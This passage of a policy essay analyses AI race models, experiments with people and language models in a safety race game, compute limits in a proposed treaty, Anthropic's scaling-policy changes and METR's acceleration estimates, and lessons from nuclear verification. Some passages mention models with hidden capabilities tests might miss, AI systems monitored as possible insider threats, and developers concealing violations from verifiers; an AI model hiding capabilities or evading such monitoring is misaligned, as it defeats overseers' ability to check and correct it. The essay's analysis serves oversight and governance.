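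The word "pause" is also misleading, because in the model it means careful development. If both states pause, one of them still wins and gets the full prize safely. A real moratorium would be harder to sustain than these borders suggest, because nobody would get the prize. Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, polls and government summits. This is evidence of growing concern, but it does not show that any government puts *C* above 1.6.

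Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to succeed takes nearly everything, but a failure ruins both. Tan finds a "suicide region" in which both rush to deploy even though the expected value of doing so is negative. Making the catastrophe worse enlarges this region rather than deterring them.

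To see why in a simplified version, let *q* be the probability that deployment ends in ruin, *D* each player's loss from ruin, and *P* the prize. A player that deploys first expects (1 − *q*)*P* − *qD*. A player that waits while its rival deploys gets no prize but still faces the same risk of ruin, so it expects −*qD*. The difference is (1 − *q*)*P*, which does not depend on *D*, so even a very large loss gives neither player a reason to wait.

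Tan concludes that "warning shots", disasters that fall short of destroying everyone, won't slow the race either, because the winner still gets the whole prize. The Hugging Face attack is slight evidence against this, since it helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. But Amodei asked for an agreement and a law, not for one company to stop alone, and Tan's argument is about players with neither an agreement nor a law. Tan proposes making players liable for twice the loss that ruin would cause one of them, or sharing the prize so that coming second is bearable.

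The size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival is certain to deploy. If there is instead a probability *w* that the rival waits when the other player does, so that nothing happens, deploying is better only if (1 − *q*)*P* is greater than *wqD*. When the chance of ruin *q* is 15 per cent and the ruin *D* is 100 times as bad as the prize *P* is good, a player should wait if *w* is above about 6 per cent. If ruin is only 10 times as bad, *w* has to be above about 57 per cent.

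Tan defends the assumption by saying that the race is already under way, so a rival will speed up by default. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) answer arguments like this by saying that no actor is guaranteed to race, and that a rival is much less likely to race if the other side holds back. They also warn that believing a race is inevitable can start one. Their claim about rivals is empirical, and the models can't settle it.

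### How people behave in a small race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested this with people, using the short two-player race that the previous section described as a model. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. As in the model, an unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward, compared with 1 for a safe move, and also paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2. A winner who had made only unsafe moves had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and the risk was proportionally lower for a winner who had made fewer of them.

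Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the predictions that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, 56 per cent of moves were unsafe in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. In the 10 per cent group, added later, 64 per cent of moves were unsafe, a statistically significant difference.

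The rules of the game may explain much of this. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move is enough to win. That move carries a risk of only 1.1, 6.7 or 10 per cent in the three groups, and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to between 99 and 109. The groups differed greatly in the penalty for playing unsafe in every round, but hardly at all in the incentive to get ahead with one unsafe move. So the result is weak evidence that people ignore risk.

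When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people were more likely to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. In their fullest analysis, the odds were about 1.8 times as high, which would raise a 45 per cent chance to 60 per cent. Part of this increase may reflect differences between pairs, since two people who are both often unsafe will seem to copy each other. In the preregistered analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline, the multiplier falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

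The paper's title refers to a different pattern, that falling behind leads players to make unsafe moves, but the evidence for it is weaker. Each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third, but only when both players had just played safe. This effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. For players who had just made an unsafe move themselves, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

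### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models. The share of unsafe moves in the first five rounds varied greatly.

| Player | Unsafe moves, rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

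The players differed in ways the average doesn't show. Pham and colleagues sorted all the races into eleven typical sequences of moves. People used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's races fell into two. People's and Claude Sonnet 5's choices depended mostly on the rival's last move. GPT-5-nano's depended more on who was ahead, and those of two Gemini models on the level of risk. Claude Opus 5 chose the unsafe move almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk.

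Telling a model what kind of executive it was playing affected its choices more than most features of the game did. In the models tested this way, switching from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. Human players' attitude to risk, measured before the game, was almost unrelated to how they played.

It is unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested this on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. The seven models in the comparison may well do better, though several of them are also small and cheap. The study therefore gives little evidence about what the most capable systems would do, but it does show that different AI models behave differently in a race.

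### Which kind of competitor to plan for

People did not behave like the players in the theory. According to Pham and colleagues, the evolutionary model of this game, with its standard settings, predicts that 99, 98 and 2 per cent of moves will be unsafe at the three levels of risk. People's actual rates were 64, 56 and 56 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han get a better fit by making players much less likely to copy success and more likely to change strategy at random. The model then reproduces the averages, but mostly by treating people's behaviour as noisy.

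The main problem for models of imitation, such as those of Han and colleagues in the previous section, is that developers may respond directly to a rival's last move. If they respond this way to a lapse, unsafe work can spread before anyone has earned anything from it. Suppose that, in the earlier example of five developers, one developer's lapse doubled the other four's 5 per cent chance of making a mistake. The average time until the industry crosses its boundary would then fall from 28 years to 16.

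Models that assume full rationality have a different weakness. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range can require companies to act on differences in value of one or two per cent, and to trust each other to do the same. If companies behave even a little as erratically as the participants did, a departure would soon occur and set off the threatened permanent race. The pacing profile, in which a leader can stop and wait, therefore looks safer.

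The experiment also complicates the case for disclosure. Participants saw every move their rival made, yet many still opened with an unsafe one. The prospect of a reply did not deter them, and unsafe play then spread as rivals responded in kind. Roussel and colleagues cite an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which knowing more about a rival's progress makes a disaster more likely. Disclosure probably helps most when it shows companies that their rivals are holding back.

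How much of this applies to AI companies is doubtful. The participants were strangers playing for £2 over about nine rounds, while companies have boards, analysts and years to think. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the argument for self-restraint depends on a disaster that hurts everyone. Still, a regulator has little reason to rely on any one theory of how companies decide. A boundary that holds only if companies calculate perfectly, or only if they copy successful competitors, could fail even if their payoffs stayed the same. It should also hold for companies that simply respond to each other's last move, and a penalty large enough to make unsafe work unprofitable may not be enough to restrain them.

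## Where to draw the boundary

The regulator in the earlier examples knew what share of developers skipped safety work and could set a limit of 20 or 30 per cent. Nobody measures that share in the real industry, so the boundary has to be based on another quantity. Outsiders must be able to measure it, it must reach its limit before harm occurs, and developers must be able to keep it below the limit. None of the four main candidates fully meets these requirements. They are the computing power used to train a model, the dangerous things a model can do, the speed of AI-assisted research, and the gap between capability and safety.

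### Four things to measure

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A developer chooses it before training starts and can stop at any point. Inspectors can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they run. But it is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same compute. Developers can also improve a model's results by using more computing power when they run it.

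In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would rather limit what models can do, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. By the time a test finds a dangerous ability, the model already exists and its developer may be using it internally. Tests can also miss abilities. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

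Fast AI-assisted research can make any other limit out of date. Developers can slow it by capping the computing power they use for research, as Larsen and Dean propose, or by waiting before they use a new model to build the next one. But "speed" can mean several things. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats AI progress as a combination of more computing power for training and better algorithms. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of researchers' output.

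Suppose that compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. If AI doubles researchers' output, algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast, but overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast. For overall progress to be twice as fast, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, which requires nine times the research output. A limit on researchers' output would therefore give a much earlier warning than the same limit on overall progress.

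Researchers' output is also harder to measure, since much of the evidence comes from asking them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that its staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

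Pacing is meant to control the gap between capability and safety, but that gap has no standard unit. The 10-point gap in the earlier example used an invented one. In practice, somebody has to judge a written argument that a model is safe enough. Amodei favours holding back models that reach certain capability levels without matching progress in safety and security. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) prefers caps on research compute for now. Lifland would let the government block dangerous models, but sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls while risk assessment is so immature.

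| Quantity | Can outsiders measure it? | Does it give warning before harm? | Can developers control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from chips and running time | Only while algorithms stay much the same | Directly |
| Dangerous capabilities | Partly, by testing a finished model | Only if tests find them before the model does damage | Indirectly |
| Speed of AI-assisted research | Roughly, with inside access | Yes, but measurements lag behind | Partly, through research compute and waiting periods |
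| Gap between capability and safety | Not in any agreed unit | Yes | Yes, by slowing down or doing more safety work |

The best arrangement is probably to limit something developers control directly, such as compute, and to adjust the limit as evidence about capability and safety comes in. This works only if the limit can change fast enough.

### Compute limits in a proposed treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 and later revised it. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits AI training to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

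| Training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | A report in advance, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | A ban |

In the monitored range, a developer would have to submit all its training code and data and estimate how much compute the run would use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities, the coalition's technical body could order a pause. It could also allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

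The lower limit for older models exists because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments can't take them back, but governments can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. An unmonitored cluster of this size, running at full speed, would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² operations and two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

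Scher and colleagues compare their limits to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The comparison supports the use of numerical limits, but training with 10²⁴ operations produces a more capable model every year, while the energy of a 150-kiloton explosion does not change.

The draft therefore lets the technical body change the limits. If waiting would be dangerous, its director-general can change them immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. If better algorithms made the limit too high and the director-general lowered it, either country could restore the old limit by withholding approval for 30 days. It would be safer for the limit to fall on a fixed schedule unless both countries agreed to stop it.

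### How fast a compute limit has to fall

Suppose that a model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If efficiency grows by a factor of *k* each year, keeping capability below a fixed level requires a compute limit of

*C*(*t*) = *C*(0) / *k*ᵗ

after *t* years. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and Scher and colleagues use this figure. The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would then have to halve about every seven and a half months.

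That rate may now be too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. If AI doubled the pace of overall progress by improving algorithms, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, and Cotra estimates a factor of two to three. Speeding up Ho and colleagues' rate by that factor puts *k* between 3² and 3³, or between 9 and 27.

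| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit must halve every | Limit after one year | Time until the limit is 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10²³ | 4.2 years |
| 9 times | 3.8 months | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.1 years |
| 27 times | 2.5 months | 3.7 × 10²² | 1.4 years |

The lower two rows are rough because they combine an industry-wide estimate from an earlier period with a later speed-up at one company. They also apply only to developers who have that company's algorithms. The rest of the world may need a long time to catch up, but a limit has to restrain the most efficient developer.

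The last column matters because 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster allowed without monitoring, can do 10²² FLOP in a week. That limit would therefore have to fall as well, from 16 chips to one in two and a half years at a threefold yearly gain, or in ten months at a 27-fold yearly gain. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

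Governments that revise a limit only once a year must start each year with a safety factor of *k*, the yearly gain in training efficiency. Scher and colleagues set their limit at about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the best models of August 2025. If efficiency triples each year, a developer could have matched DeepSeek-V3 by August 2026 without exceeding the limit. That may be harmless, since DeepSeek-V3 did not cause a catastrophe, but the factor of three was also supposed to cover uncertainty about where danger begins.

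Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If efficiency normally triples each year, that is almost two years of progress at once. A schedule based on the average rate would not have allowed for it.

Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that makes frontier AI more efficient, so that the compute limit doesn't have to keep falling. They think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and reward whistleblowers. Even a partly successful ban would help. If it halved the exponential growth rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, efficiency would rise 1.7-fold a year and the limit would have to halve only every 15 months. But a ban on research is far more intrusive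 than a limit on compute.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also set a boundary for itself. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to define levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not provide those safeguards, so the policy limited how far capability could get ahead of safety.

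Anthropic gave up that promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic as writing of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Amodei gave a fuller defence in November, arguing that stopping is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei also thinks that a leading company has more influence over other companies' safety practices, but admits that being in the lead speeds up the field.

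This position is partly supported by Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company that is level with its rival does not reduce the danger by slowing down alone. But the same objection applies to almost every promise a single company can make, and a company that drops such promises has no boundary until others agree to one. "We would stop if we believed it was unsafe" is also much weaker than the old promise, because it depends on the future judgement of people whose company would lose by stopping.

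### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic still has a threshold for AI-accelerated research, revised in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which has been in force since 8 July. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two years would have at the earlier rate. Zinner explains that AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic only has to expect the doubling, not observe it.

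Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Anthropic expressed less confidence in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

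METR read both the public and private versions and thought the public one understated the acceleration. The public version gave the factor as "less than 2", while one of the private figures implied 1.97, with a wide margin of error. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not, so the dispute is more about whether "less than 2" was a fair description than about whether the threshold had been crossed.

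METR's figures from October show how wide that margin is. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's internal capability index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

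METR based its conclusions mostly on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable if the danger is a race, but the redactions prevent the public from checking whether the company has crossed its own line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to demand the full report.

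### What happened when Anthropic met it

Anthropic's view changed over about two weeks, in the documents for its planned IPO. On 26 October it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where research is heading.

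Acting on expectations is sensible, because benchmark results only show the effect of past research. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from METR's public report, without relying on forecasts, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

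Meeting the threshold did not trigger a pause. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its plans for this stage are mostly about security and oversight. It wants to record all critical development activity and use AI to look for dangerous behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. It also plans to test more systematically whether its models are aligned, and to improve its internal testing of safeguards against misuse.

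Anthropic took steps to slow down on 30 November. It paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also delayed a large training run by six weeks and adopted the 14-day wait before using new models for research. Amodei presents these steps as a voluntary start on the legislation he proposes.

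Lifland estimates how much such steps would delay the full automation of AI research.

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one large training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months |

The estimates come from a forecasting model with very uncertain inputs, and Lifland thinks the figure for the training run is slightly too low. But they suggest that pausing the training run, which sounds like the largest measure, has the least effect, because research continues during the pause. Pausing public releases protects the public from misuse of new models, but it does not slow research inside a company that keeps using them.

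Lifland welcomes the waiting period but considers Anthropic's response far too small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume research only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland and Amodei differ mainly over how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. A modest domestic slowdown might allow enough time if the extra safety work takes a year or two, but Lifland expects it to take many years, longer than the American lead over China would allow.

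Some of Anthropic's conduct weakens Amodei's case. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Amodei called for a slower race while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up. This doesn't prove bad faith, since in the models of a race, a company may want everyone to slow down and still not slow down alone. But it is a reason not to rely on the company's intentions as a boundary.

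### When no boundary can be held

A boundary is useless if nobody can tell which side of it the industry is on. Given the relative error in METR's main estimate, a measured acceleration anywhere between about 1.4 and 2.5 is compatible with a true value of 2. A company that wanted to be confident of staying below 2 would have to act when the measurement reached about 1.4, not far above 1, which means no acceleration. Measuring also takes time. METR released its results twelve weeks after starting its investigation on 12 August. At double speed, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those twelve weeks as it used to make in about 24.

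Other developers can also make a boundary impossible to hold. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. These estimates don't count any benefit the delay brings to safety work, but a boundary that covers only some developers is temporary unless the others join.

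Even a global limit on training may come too late, which would mean the industry is already outside the viability kernel for the available tools. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for a world without AI that can do much of the work of AI research. They warn that once such systems exist, governments must also control how people use them, which requires more invasive measures. METR's findings suggest that the industry is at or near that point. The research ban also becomes harder to enforce, because it relies on the small number of people able to do the research, and a company with capable AI agents needs fewer of them. A treaty signed today would therefore have to limit the computing power developers use to run their best models for research, as well as the computing power they use to train new ones.

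A limit on computing power, wherever it is set, could fail if someone found a completely different way of building AI that needed far less compute than current methods. Developers could then work without large clusters and stay under the limit.

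## Detecting a crossing in time

A limit helps only if someone notices in time to act when a developer crosses it. Negotiators of nuclear treaties have faced the same problem since the 1950s. Paul Nitze, who advised Ronald Reagan on arms control, formulated the standard they settled on in the 1980s: if the other side breaks a treaty in a militarily significant way, verification must reveal it early enough for an effective response. Thielmann (2010), in *New START Verification*, applies much the same test to the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia signed that year. Verification can miss small violations and still meet this standard, but it fails if it reveals a large one too late, however good the evidence.

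### How much room a limit needs

The standard amounts to an inequality. Let *v* be the speed at which a violator moves past the limit, *D* the time until others detect this, and *R* the time from then until their response stops it. The violator covers a distance of *v*(*D* + *R*) in the meantime, so the limit works only if

margin > *v*(*D* + *R*).

Many quantities in AI grow by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. If the limited quantity doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^((*D* + *R*)/*d*) before the response takes effect. Suppose it doubles every nine months, and detection (*D*) and response (*R*) take three months each. It then grows 1.59-fold (2^(6/9)), so the limit can be at most 63 per cent of the harmful level. A limit at 80 per cent would be too high, because harm would begin 2.9 months after the crossing, just before anyone detected it.

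| Detection and response together | Highest workable limit if the quantity doubles every 9 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 93% of the harmful level | 84% |
| 6 months | 63% | 35% |
| 12 months | 40% | 13% |
| 24 months | 16% | 2% |

Detection could take longer than three months. METR's assessment of Anthropic took twelve weeks even with the company's cooperation, and a developer that was hiding something would take longer to investigate. Such a developer might also speed up once it decided to cheat, so *v* should be the fastest speed a violator could reach, not the industry's usual speed.

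Slow detection also shrinks the viability kernel. In the earlier example, the gap between capability and safety had a limit of 10 points and grew by 2 points a month, and the regulator could wait until it reached 6 before braking. If the regulator learns the size of the gap three months late, the gap has grown by another 6 points in the meantime, so the regulator has to start braking when the reported gap is zero.

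### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It has set values for most of the terms in the inequality. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a country might be able to make one bomb. Conversion time is how long the country would need to turn the material into metal parts for the bomb. The goals in the last column come from the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary.

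| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as a pure compound such as an oxide | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

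In every row the goal is at least as long as the conversion time. A country that diverted plutonium metal could finish the parts in ten days, almost three weeks before inspectors had to notice. Conversion time doesn't include transport or assembling the bomb, which adds some slack, but the goals include no time for a response. So for the most dangerous material, the goals don't meet Nitze's standard unless assembly takes long enough to make up the difference. According to FDD (2017), a policy institute in Washington, the IAEA in practice gives more weight to whether a significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting period, usually a year, than to whether it would have quickly noticed a sudden diversion.

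Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take samples. The IAEA designs its sampling plans for a detection probability of either 90 or 20 per cent. Repeating a weak check raises the chance of detection but takes time. If monthly checks each have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding a violation, inspectors need eleven months for a 90 per cent chance of finding it. In the nine-month example, with three months for the response, the limit would then have to be set at 34 per cent of the harmful level instead of 63 per cent.

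These methods work only on material that inspectors know about. Routine inspections uncovered none of the worst violations that Ifft (2014) describes in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*. Inspectors found most of Iraq's illegal nuclear work only after the first Gulf War gave them access to the sites. A dissident group revealed Iran's secret uranium enrichment, and the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production became known because a leak killed people nearby.

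The IAEA has since gained wider powers to look for undeclared material, but proving that none exists is slow. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports on 137 countries that had accepted these powers. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them was in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

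### A year's warning in Iran

Iran's 2015 deal with six world powers came closest to writing the inequality into an agreement. The American negotiators worked from the breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it broke the limits. They estimated that this was two to three months before the deal and wanted it to be at least a year. Iran therefore agreed to run about 5,000 centrifuges for enrichment and to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas or its equivalent. Inspectors had frequent access to the enrichment plants. If they had needed a month to detect a breakout, governments would have had eleven months to respond.

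Detection worked, but the Iran nuclear deal did not survive. The United States withdrew in May 2018, while Iran was still keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019, and the IAEA confirmed this almost immediately. By July 2024 the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, put the breakout time at one or two weeks. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and the IAEA then lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten significant quantities. The United Nations reimposed its sanctions in September 2025, and in October Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended.

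The one-year warning time was meant to protect against a sudden rush to build a bomb. Iran instead shortened it step by step over several years, in full view of inspectors for most of that time, and no single step led to a response that restored it. A breakout time calculated from declared plants also gives no protection against secret plants.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some events would require an on-site inspection. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. The two governments also disagreed about procedures. They never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out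 underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 70 suspicious events a year and one of them is a secret test. Inspecting three events at random would give a 4 per cent chance of finding it, and inspecting seven would give a 10 per cent chance. If ten of the events were tests, the chances of finding at least one would rise to 37 and 68 per cent. Seismologists can't say whether a 68 per cent chance of catching a large testing programme is good enough. As Daley says, the proposals for three and seven inspections were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept.

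Opponents of a nuclear test ban could also exploit real technical doubts. A country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though how well this worked would depend on geology and construction. Opponents assumed conditions that favored the cheater, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out. Joint technical work eventually narrowed such disputes. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. The treaty's monitoring network has 337 facilities, but the treaty has never entered into force.

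### When inspections end

New START, the treaty Thielmann assessed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year and had to notify the other when it moved weapons into or out of service. Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors had to visit to count the warheads on a missile. By early 2014 both sides were using all their inspections, according to Ifft, and had exchanged more than 3,000 notifications.

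Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, and it expired in February 2026. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank critical of arms control with Russia, writes that the United States kept to the limits until the treaty expired and still appears to be doing so. But neither side can now send inspectors to check the other's warheads.

The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, shows what can happen after inspections stop. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and The Foreign Service Journal (2020) argues that this left the treaty open to violation. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*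 reports that the United States raised suspicions about a new Russian missile from 2013 onwards. Russia denied any violation and deployed several battalions of the missile. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

A slow response can still come in time if the violation also develops slowly. American satellites spotted an illegal Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union did not agree to dismantle it until 1989. That was soon enough because a radar of that size takes many years to build, and the Soviet Union had not finished it. The United States also spent six years on the INF dispute before it withdrew from the treaty. A delay that long matters more when the quantity being limited doubles every nine months, because it grows 256-fold in six years.

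### What outsiders can check in a data centre

For AI, the nearest equivalent of plutonium is the specialised chip, which is expensive and hard to make and uses a lot of electricity. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), outsiders can verify today, or could soon, how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how the developer divides it between training models and running them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as possible now. But inspections take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits, and the strictest form of audit, with continuous monitoring for active deception, is not yet feasible.

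*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is the fullest assessment of how far governments could verify different agreements, today and after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
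| Rules for computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A limit on AI training belongs in the second row. To verify one, governments would have to install special monitoring hardware in data centres and build a data centre that both sides trust, where computers could examine confidential records without revealing them. Harack and colleagues think this could take only a few years. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can spread training over many small sites at little cost, algorithms improve fast, and even intelligence agencies have to submit to checks. This makes their conclusion more reassuring than it would be if they had assumed that all training happened in a few giant buildings.

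A delay before governments can verify a limit is itself a problem. If the quantity being limited doubles every nine months, it grows about sixfold in two years and a hundredfold in five. Until verification is possible, a limit agreed now would depend on trust or ordinary intelligence work during the fastest part of the race.

### Recomputing random samples

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system meant to shorten this wait. Governments could add it to existing data centres, using mostly parts already on the market. The system would check whether computers did the work their owner says they did, even if the owner and the inspector are governments hostile to each other.

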